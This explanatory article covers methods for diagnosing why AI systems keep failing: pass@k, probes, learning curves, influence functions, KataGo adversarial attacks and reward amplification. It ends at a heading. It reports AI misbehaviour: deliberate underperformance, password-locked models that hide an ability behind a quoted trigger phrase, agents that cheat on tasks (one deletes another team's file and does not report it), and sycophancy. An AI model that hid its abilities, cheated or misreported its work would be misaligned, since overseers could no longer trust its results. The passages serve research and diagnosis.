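GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort fit OpenAI's account. On the standard setup, the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. Extra computation apparently helped most when the model had to reconstruct what it had already worked out. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% with its memory restored, so memory doesn't explain everything, and the newer models are also better at the games.

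### Comparing model sizes and reading activations

Another test is to train several models of different sizes on the same data. If models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion weights all fail at about 30% of peg insertions, size is not the limit, and the team should look at the inputs or the labels. If the error rate falls steadily as size increases, more capacity helps, but this doesn't prove that the small model was incapable of the task. Larger models often learn more from the same examples, so more data might have helped the small one just as much.

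Small models can do surprisingly well when trained for one task. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize lists Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is presumably far larger, at 10.3%. The test conditions may differ, but the result makes it hard to blame the larger model's failures on having too few weights.

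Researchers can use a probe to check whether the needed information is inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers its layers produce as it processes an input. For the peg robot, researchers would record the activations for a few thousand images, label each image "aligned" or "jammed", train the probe on most of them, and test it on the rest. Always guessing "aligned" would score 70%, so a probe that scores 95% on new images shows that the camera captures the difference. Activations are computed from the input, so they can't contain information about the peg that the input lacks.

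A score of 70% is harder to interpret. The network may never have had the information, may have lost it in an earlier layer, or may have stored it in a form that a simple probe can't read. A more powerful probe might find it, but it might also compute the answer itself, in which case its score would be little evidence of what the network has computed. A network may also carry information that it never uses, including after training has changed its behavior.

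### Sampling many times

If a system succeeds even occasionally, it has the ability in some form. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. With independent attempts that each succeed with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw $n$ samples, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of $k$ samples that contain a success:

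$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

Putting $c/n$ into the first formula instead would give an estimate that is too low on average.

Pass@k can be misleading when answers are easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing gets a pass@10 of 94%. Letter-counting answers are also easy to guess, because most are small numbers. On tests like these, someone has to read the reasoning behind the successful attempts to rule out guesses. More attempts also help only when failures are random. If a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems, then with 100 attempts per problem it will solve an average of 63% of them at least once. If it always solves one problem and never solves the other 99, it will still solve only 1%.

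Repeated failure is weaker evidence about whether a system can do a task than success is. By the rule of three, a system that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 1.2%.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Pass@k is central to a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks a model's answers to mathematics or coding problems and rewards correct ones. Models trained this way improved so much that many researchers thought they had learned new ways of reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared them with their base models, the versions before this training. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when given many. The base models could also already produce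 the reasoning that the trained models wrote, so Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits how well the trained model can reason. Distillation, in which a model trains on the output of a stronger one, did add new patterns of reasoning.

Training can raise a model's average pass@1 while lowering its average pass@256. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

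*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports much of this account. It examined 29 grade-school mathematics problems that the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved all 29. Its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so it had failed mainly because the original test used only its most probable answer. But the paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning. In the 2,000 training steps after an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under a lenient scoring rule, though better formatting accounted for more of the total improvement.

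Other researchers had already objected that short training runs on familiar problems are a poor test. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes their view that a model can discover new solutions if the tasks are novel and the training lasts long enough. A stronger reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026), followed individual problems through training instead of comparing totals. Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable, including problems from a held-out benchmark, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the total fell. When training updated the model only on the hardest group of problems, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. These results weaken the inference that Yue and colleagues drew from falling totals, since a total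 can fall while a model learns something new.

Part of the disagreement is about what "able" means. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary if it adds a problem to that set, and improves efficiency if the model solves a problem already in it more reliably. But a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, it will eventually produce every finite answer. Its boundary then already includes every problem with a finite answer. By this definition, a base model can write a long, difficult mathematical proof by chance, even if no feasible number of attempts would make that likely. It is therefore more useful to ask how many attempts a success takes, a number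 that training can change enormously.

A developer can reasonably work from the survey's conclusion that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may add new behavior on problems just beyond its reach. Better feedback has a good chance of fixing a failure that the model avoids in 5% of attempts, but if the model never succeeds in hundreds of attempts, there is no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, meaning a planned order of problems, can overcome this obstacle. Demonstrations from a person or a stronger model are another way to overcome it.

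### Abilities hidden on purpose

Sampling can miss an ability that a model has learned not to show. To study this, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) created models with a known hidden ability. Each problem appeared in the training data in two forms. The model learned to copy a strong model's answer when the right password, by default "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", came before and after the problem, and a weak model's answer when the password was missing or wrong. Four fifths of the weak examples contained a wrong password, so that the model would respond to the exact words rather than to any unusual text.

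The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored it fully, and sometimes unlocked skills the demonstrations didn't cover. Reinforcement learning often worked too. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues hid abilities more thoroughly, and on a coding task only fine-tuning recovered them.

The same fine-tuning procedure can test whether a model with a persistent failure already has the ability it needs. If 20 demonstrations remove the failure on many new cases, the model probably had most of what it needed, because so few examples can teach only a limited amount. The test is stronger with a control, which is a comparable model that never had the ability. If the control improves just as much from the same examples, the demonstrations taught the skill instead of revealing it. A result where fine-tuning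 doesn't remove the failure is less informative, because the examples may have been poor or the ability too well hidden.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is no longer confined to models that researchers lock on purpose. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists it among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about.

### Whether other models avoid the failure

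A team can also check whether anyone else's system avoids the failure. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's rate is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. Rates across 20 models ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough (Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%), but that uncertainty is small next to the range across models.

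The low scores show that an agent can get through these scenarios almost without cheating, so the tasks don't force the behavior. Gemini 3.8 Flash might still be unable to do the same, since it has different weights and may be a smaller model. But weak general reasoning is an unlikely explanation for its score. On the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, ARC Prize lists Gemini 3.8 Flash at 89.2% and xAI's Grok 4.7 at 61.4%, yet Grok cheated less often, in 50.9% of runs. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly found in its own cybersecurity tests that training techniques substantially shape cheating, "not just raw capability", as quoted by The Decoder.

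A model may still be unable to recognize that an action counts as cheating. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI, the same institute, asked models about their own attempts to cheat. The models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed. The institute says this may reflect genuine misunderstanding, but warns that such self-reports are unreliable. A better test for Gemini 3.8 Flash would be to fine-tune it on a few examples of honest work and see whether it cheats less in scenarios it hasn't seen.

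## Testing whether the right examples are missing

A system that can do a task may still fail because its training included too few examples of the situations where it fails. This can be true even after many corrections, since most corrections come from common situations. A robotaxi company might collect a million corrections, including 200,000 about lane changes but none about a police officer waving cars through a red light.

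### How rare situations drop out of the data

Suppose a situation arises on average once in 100,000 examples. The chance that a random sample of 100,000 examples doesn't contain it is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\Big)^{100{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

If a situation occurs once in every 100,000 examples on average, about 37% of random samples of 100,000 lack it, and another 37% contain it exactly once. By the rule of three, a team needs about 300,000 examples for a 95% chance of including it at least once. One example is rarely enough to learn from. Language models, for instance, often make up answers about facts that their training text mentions only once. To get 50 examples of the situation on average, the team would have to collect five million examples.

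Random tests have the same gap. A test of 10,000 random cases has a 90% chance of including no example of the situation. Even in a very large test, the failure would barely change the score, because a system that always fails in this situation loses only 0.001 percentage points of overall accuracy.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the rarity of safety-critical events is the root cause of the safety problem in self-driving. They combine it with the high dimensionality of driving, meaning that many features of a scene vary at once. For example, a dangerous situation might require five independent conditions, such as darkness, rain, a parked truck, a pedestrian behind it and a cyclist alongside. If each condition holds in a tenth of all scenes, all five occur together in one scene out of 100,000. With 30 such conditions there are 142,506 possible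 sets of five, so a fleet will regularly meet combinations that are each very rare.

"Root cause" is a strong claim, however, because a rare situation can also expose a weak sensor or a badly weighted objective. In that case, rarity explains why engineers found the fault so late, but not what the fault is. Human takeovers add some of the missing situations to the data, but rare situations produce few takeovers.

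### Learning curves

To find out whether more data of the same kind would help, engineers can train copies of a model on larger and larger parts of the data and measure the error of each copy. They then fit a curve such as

$$E(n) = c + a\,n^{-b},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples, $c$ is the floor that the error approaches, $a$ sets how much error more data can remove, and $b$ sets how quickly it does so.

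Suppose the error is 26% with 1,000 examples, 18% with 4,000 and 14% with 16,000. The first quadrupling of the data removed 8 points and the second removed 4. If each further quadrupling removes half as much as the one before, the error will be 12% at 64,000 examples and 11% at 256,000, and it will never fall below 10%. The team would need sixteen times as much data to reduce the error from 14% to 11%.

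This forecast is sensitive to small changes in the measurements. If the third measurement had been 13% instead of 14%, the estimated floor would have been 4.7%, and if it had been 15%, the floor would have been 13.2%. With 500 test cases, an error rate of 14% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce either measurement. Measuring at more training sizes and using larger test sets makes the estimate steadier.

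Even an accurate estimate of the floor isn't enough to identify the cause. The failure rate of the peg-inserting robot without a sense of touch would level off at 30% however many demonstrations it copied. Contradictory labels, a grader that rewards the wrong behavior, or a test that differs from the training conditions also produces a floor. Missing data can produce one too. If a tenth of the test cases involve a situation that arises once in 100,000 training examples, the curve may flatten near 10% and start to fall again only after millions more examples. If the people collecting data never go where the situation occurs, the curve won't fall again.

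Whether more data helps depends largely on what kind of data the team adds. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Lin and colleagues collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots. They varied the number of environments, objects and demonstrations, and tested how well the policies worked in new environments and with new objects. Performance roughly followed a power law in the number of environments and objects, and adding these helped more than adding demonstrations. A team that kept recording in the same rooms could therefore see performance level off and conclude that the robot had reached its limit, when a few new rooms would have helped. Using a collection plan based on these results, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon to train policies for two tasks that succeeded about 90% of the time in new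 environments with unfamiliar objects.

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) studies scaling in self-driving, where a model predicts how other road users will move and plans the car's own path. A team investigating a persistent failure needs a separate scaling curve for the situation in which the car fails, because average performance across all driving can keep improving while one rare failure stays as frequent as before.

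### Targeted examples against random ones

A more direct test is to add examples of the failing situation and check whether they help more than the same number of ordinary examples. Consider a kitchen robot that has learned from 20,000 demonstrations and often drops drinking glasses. Glasses appear in one demonstration out of 200, so it has seen about 100. The engineers train two more copies, one with 1,000 extra demonstrations drawn at random from the usual tasks and one with 1,000 extra demonstrations that all involve glasses. They then test each copy on 400 attempts with glasses and 400 with other objects. The results might look like this:

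| Training data | Failures with glasses | Failures with other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original 20,000 | 60% | 5% |
| Plus 1,000 random | 58% | 5% |
| Plus 1,000 with glasses | 22% | 5% |

The random batch contains only about five glasses and barely changes the failure rate. The targeted batch lowers it by 36 percentage points more than the random batch does, with a 95% confidence interval from 30 to 42 points. Without the random batch, the engineers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from the glasses or from the extra data and training. Both batches should come from the same demonstrators and get the same number of training steps, and the test should use glasses and kitchens that appear in neither. Each run is worth repeating because two training runs on identical data can give different results.

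If the targeted batch had left the failure rate at 58%, the engineers would have good reason to look for another cause, such as a camera that can't detect clear glass. Before that, they could plot a learning curve for the glass demonstrations alone to check whether 1,000 was too few.

Success can be ambiguous too, because targeted examples often come with better labels. Suppose a company hires experts to write 1,000 replies to users who are wrong about medicine, and its chatbot then stops agreeing with such users. The earlier data may have lacked medical conversations, or it may have included plenty in which raters rewarded agreement. To find out which, the company can have its usual raters label the same 1,000 conversations and train another copy on those labels. If this copy improves too, the conversations were missing. If only the experts' replies help, the usual raters were teaching the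 wrong behavior.

### Tracing a failure to training examples

Sometimes the training set does cover the situation, and the failure comes from particular examples in it. Training-data attribution tries to find them. The simplest method is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for each of a million examples would take a million training runs. An influence function estimates the change without retraining. If $f$ is some measure of the model's behavior and $\ell(z)$ is the loss on a training example $z$, the influence of that example is

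$$\Psi(z) = -\nabla_\theta f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z).$$

The matrix $H$ is the Hessian, which describes how the training loss curves around the trained weights. The product $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z)$ estimates how the weights would shift if $z$ counted slightly more in training, and multiplying by $\nabla_\theta f$ converts this shift into an estimated change in behavior. Dividing that change by the number of training examples and reversing its sign gives the estimated effect of removing $z$.

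For example, a model with one weight that learns the average of 2, 4 and 9 sets that weight to 5. If the loss is half the squared error, $H$ is 1 and the influence of the 9 on the weight is 4. The estimated effect of removing the 9 is $-4/3$, which would give an average of 3.67, but the true average of 2 and 4 is 3. The estimate improves with more data, and with 1,000 numbers the estimated effect of removing one is off by only 0.1%.

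Attribution is harder for robots, because what matters is whether a whole attempt succeeds, and a test rollout comes with no record of the right action at each step. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, solve this by weighting influences by the outcome. They run the trained policy several times and give each rollout $\tau$ a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 for success and −1 for failure. For each action $a'$ that the robot took in a situation $s'$, they estimate how much its log-probability would rise if training gave more weight to an action $a$ demonstrated in a situation $s$. The score of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

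$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in an attempt. Suppose half the rollouts succeed, and the double sum divided by $T$ averages 1 in the successful rollouts and 3 in the failed ones. The score is $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$. This demonstration encourages failure more than success, so it is a candidate for removal.

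On RoboMimic, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, training on less than a third of the data, chosen this way, could match the best existing results for policies of the same type. Agia and colleagues report similar gains on real robots. Every demonstration in their setup completes its task, so discarding failed demonstrations would not have found the harmful ones. Choosing demonstrations by some common measures of quality led to worse policies than choosing at random. The method can also score newly collected demonstrations, which helps a team decide which to add.

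Influence scores are estimates, and large networks break some of the assumptions behind them. The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upward in every direction. Training usually stops earlier, and in a large network many changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so $H$ may have no usable inverse. Agia and colleagues therefore approximate the Hessian and assume that the formula remains meaningful. The formula also describes the effect of a small change to one example. If 50 near copies of a bad demonstration cause a failure together, removing any one of them changes little, so each may get a low score. A team can check the scores by removing the suspected examples from one copy of the data and an equal number of random examples from another, then retraining on each.

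*Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) traces bad answers to the preference data behind a reward model. The method represents each answer by the activations in the reward model's last layer, and each training comparison by the preferred answer's activations minus the rejected answer's. Training raises the reward in the direction of these differences. For a bad answer, the method adds comparisons, nearest first, until a weighted average of their differences matches the answer's activations as closely as the full training set allows.

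In one example, a user wanted to look professional at a job interview in a coffee shop, and the model suggested soft leggings or high-rise jeans. The method traced this advice partly to a comparison about comfortable pants, in which the preferred answer recommended leggings. That was reasonable for that question but misleading for the interview.

To correct such errors, Liu and colleagues train the reward model in reverse on the identified comparisons, which weakens their effect. They then fine-tune the policy on the prompts it had answered badly, with a KL penalty to preserve its answers to other prompts. They tested this on dialogue and summarization with models of 1.3 to 7 billion weights. Of 500 test answers for each model and task, 24% to 29% were unsatisfactory, which they attributed to about 2% of the reward model's training data. As judged by GPT-4, the corrected models' answers beat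 the SFT model's 4 to 13 percentage points more often than ordinary RLHF's did.

The improvement doesn't prove that the method found the right 2%. The main experiments compare it with ordinary RLHF, which lacks the extra round of fine-tuning on difficult prompts, and not with the same procedure applied to randomly chosen comparisons. One of the two judges was the reward model that had picked out the bad answers, although GPT-4 gave similar results. The method addresses misleading data, so it can't identify a comparison that nobody collected, though a bad answer far from every comparison in the training set may be a sign that one is missing.

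### Data or architecture in Go programs

Researchers have tested whether missing data or network design explains a failure in programs that play Go far better than people. In Go, two players place black and white stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. KataGo, the strongest open-source program, learned by playing against itself. Researchers later trained a second program, called an adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary leads KataGo to form a ring-shaped group, which KataGo misjudges and loses. It won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, but it otherwise plays so badly that amateurs can beat it.

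KataGo may have trained on too few rings, because they are rare when it plays itself. The other possible cause was its convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighboring points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which would fail on large rings.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations. To test whether data was missing, they examined versions of KataGo whose developer had started a small share of its practice games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. They also ran nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18% of its games, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. To test the architecture, they trained a new program from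 scratch with a vision transformer, a network that can directly relate distant points on the board. They then trained new adversaries against each defended system. The team's summary, *Beyond the Board*, adds a result for KataGo's December 2023 version.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
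| KataGo, May 2024, with more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Visits measure how much the program searches before it moves. About 64 are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. More search generally makes an attack harder, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the rest.

The added examples worked against the attacks they covered. KataGo's defended versions stopped losing to the original adversary, and in the nine-round experiment each new version quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against in over 95% of games. But new adversaries won with rings of a different size or with different stones inside, which people find no harder to handle. The nine-round version had trained on a great many rings and still lost to new ones. As with the robot demonstrations, variety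 seems to have mattered more than the number of examples.

KataGo's developer gave a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings differ in size, in the empty points they enclose, in how close the neighboring groups are to capture, and in many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Practice games cover ordinary fights well, but too little of what KataGo learns from those fights carries over to rings.

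A second weakness fits the missing-data account even more closely. In the gift attack, as Tseng and colleagues call it, KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position. The adversary won 91% of games this way against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the network had the information. But the developer estimates that the exact form of the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and he found that changing the rule didn't change the network's predictions in gift-attack positions.

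The vision transformer's defeats show that the weakness doesn't depend on convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, since playing only against itself gives a program little pressure to explore unusual positions. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would help.

A later experiment suggests that architecture does matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers on the same million human games. Each network then played the original type of adversary from 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times per opening, according to an earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). The adversary's attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional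 network and 24% against the mixed one. Because both networks trained on the same games, the difference must come from the networks themselves, so the number of examples needed depends partly on the design.

However, the adversary in that test had not trained against the mixed network, and such tests can make a defense look much stronger than it is. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the original adversary at 512 visits, but it lost 78% to an adversary trained against it, even when the transformer searched far more.

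In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator attributes its mistakes on ring-shaped groups both to the rarity of such groups and to rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail on rings. After Wu added many examples by hand, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. It still misjudges some unusual combinations, and Wu says nobody knows how to make a network fully reliable on them, although people usually grasp the idea soon after someone explains it.

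## When training rewards the failure

A system can have the ability and enough examples to behave correctly and still fail, because the failure earns a higher score in training than the right behavior. Developers rarely intend this. Most training combines several goals, such as accuracy, safety and a pleasant style, and one goal may reward what another penalizes. In a self-driving car, for instance, a rule meant to keep traffic moving can conflict with one that requires stopping. Further corrections then work only if they outweigh the reward for the failure.

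### How training amplifies a small advantage

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train on preferences without a separate reward model, derives the best policy under the RLHF objective in a few lines. With $r$ for the reward model's score, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

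where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

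Now suppose a behavior appears in a share $p$ of the starting model's answers and adds $\Delta$ to the score of any answer that contains it. Its share $p'$ under the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

If a chatbot uses an odd metaphor in 0.1% of its answers, the metaphor adds 0.5 to the score, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of the metaphor grow by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, and it then appears in about 13% of answers. If the metaphor added 1 to the score, it would appear in 96%.

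The same formula shows how a correction can work and still leave the failure in place. Suppose a reward for lively style adds 0.8 to answers with the metaphor, and the developers introduce a penalty against it:

| Penalty | Net advantage | Share of answers with the metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 13% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.01% |

A penalty of 0.3 cuts the failure rate by more than four fifths, but the metaphor is still about 130 times as common as in the starting model. Actual rates will differ from these because real training stops short of the optimum and uses the same weights for every prompt.

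Average scores can also hide the effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proves that a behavior becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers, where $r$ is an answer's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Under a strong penalty, the behavior becomes more common if answers with it score higher on average. Under a weak one, a few answers with very high scores can make it more common even if its average score is lower. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers agree with a user's mistake and the other half correct it. Every correcting answer scores 0, while 90% of the agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 10% score 1. Agreeing answers score lower on average, and their share falls from 50% to 45% with $\beta = 1$, but it rises above 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$.

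### Tests for a conflicting objective

An easy way to test whether a reward model rewards a suspected behavior is to score pairs of answers that differ only in that behavior. A team might take 200 answers, write a second version of each with the behavior added or removed, and compare the scores. Any edit can make an answer clumsier, so the team should also score neutral edits of about the same size. If adding agreement raises the score by 0.4 on average and neutral edits leave it unchanged, the model rewards agreement.

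Best-of-$n$ sampling shows what happens as selection for high reward gets stronger. The model writes $n$ answers to each prompt, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. If 5% of answers contain the behavior and the behavior doesn't affect the score, 5% of the selected answers will contain it for any $n$. If answers with the behavior always score highest, the best of 32 will contain it $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or 81%, of the time. The test is quick because it requires no training, and it finds rare high-scoring answers that an average can miss.

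Neither test shows that the reward caused the failure in the finished model. To show that, the team has to train again without the suspected reward term, using the same data, starting model and number of steps. Removing a term also weakens the total reward relative to the KL penalty, so a useful control is a run that removes a different term of similar size. If several terms reward the same behavior, the failure can persist even when the removed term contributed to it. In the example above, if two terms each add 1 to the metaphor's score, the metaphor appears in nearly all answers, and removing one term still leaves it in 96%.

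Varying a term's weight gives more information than removing it. In the example with an advantage of 0.5, the metaphor's share is 0.1% at zero weight, 1.2% at half weight, 13% at full weight and 96% at double weight. The team should also measure whatever the term was meant to improve. If most of the lively style remains at half weight, the team can lower the weight. If style and failure decline together, the team needs a grader that can distinguish the two.

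It helps to first check whether the failure occurs mostly in one product mode or one data source, because developers often apply a reward to only part of the training.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI used several of these methods to find out why its models kept mentioning goblins. According to its April 2026 account, the investigation began in November 2025 with complaints that GPT-5.1 was too familiar in conversation. Staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

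The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. Its system prompt told the model to use language playfully, and that alone might have explained why the mentions clustered there.

OpenAI next had Codex, its coding agent, compare answers produced during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

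OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared without the prompt. It found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion in both conditions. It concluded that the habit had transferred, and that training on the model's own outputs had probably strengthened it. Developers often reuse a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, and the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

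If a model fine-tuned on recycled examples uses a metaphor as often as they do, the next round of reinforcement learning starts from that rate. By the amplification formula, a metaphor that rises from 0.1% to 13% in one round would then reach 96% in the next under the same reward.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, as quoted by The Decoder, forbids talking about such creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query.

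The cluster is only a correlation. Retiring the personality provides stronger evidence because it was an intervention. GPT-5.4's mentions fell afterward, which shows that the Nerdy mode was producing many of them. But the mode combined a prompt with a trained habit, and retiring it can't separate their effects. The rise in GPT-5.5 shows that the habit no longer needed the prompt.

The reward comparison is harder to judge because answers to the same task can differ in many ways. An answer that mentions a goblin might score higher because it is more playful, not because of the goblin. Training would make goblins more common either way, since a behavior only has to occur alongside high reward to spread. But if the reward favors whimsy in general, as the raccoons and pigeons suggest it may have, a penalty on the word "goblin" would leave the model many other creatures to mention. Scoring pairs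 of answers that differ only in that word would show whether the reward favors goblins specifically.

The account of how the habit spread is plausible but less firmly supported. Goblin mentions grew in parallel with and without the prompt, which is consistent with transfer, but another reward in the same run could have raised both rates. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, and doesn't report the effect of each separately. Four small training runs, one for each combination of reward and filter being present or absent, would show how much each contributed. The reward also explains only why the model mentioned goblins more often, not why it mentioned them in the first place.

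### Sycophancy and human preferences

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported early evidence that human ratings encourage sycophancy. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and used these to predict which answer people had chosen. The predictions were right for 71.3% of new pairs. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features, although truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

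No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but optimization can enlarge a small effect. If a reward model learned that answers that agree with the user win 56% of otherwise equal comparisons, it would score them 0.24 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, that difference multiplies the odds of agreement by 11, enough to raise it from 5% of answers to 37%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, with mixed results. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, a method called best-of-$n$ sampling, the chosen answers conformed less to users' mistaken beliefs and repeated fewer of the users' errors about who wrote a poem. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, however, models increasingly repeated such errors and adapted their feedback to the user's tastes. Best-of-$n$ sampling is therefore an imperfect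 guide to the effects of training, which uses other prompts and changes the model as it goes.

In a further experiment with 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive answer that confirmed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually favored a correction with an explanation, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had selected each false answer from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Graders who can't check an answer may reward whatever sounds convincing, which can also encourage a model to oversell its work.

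#### The 2025 rollback

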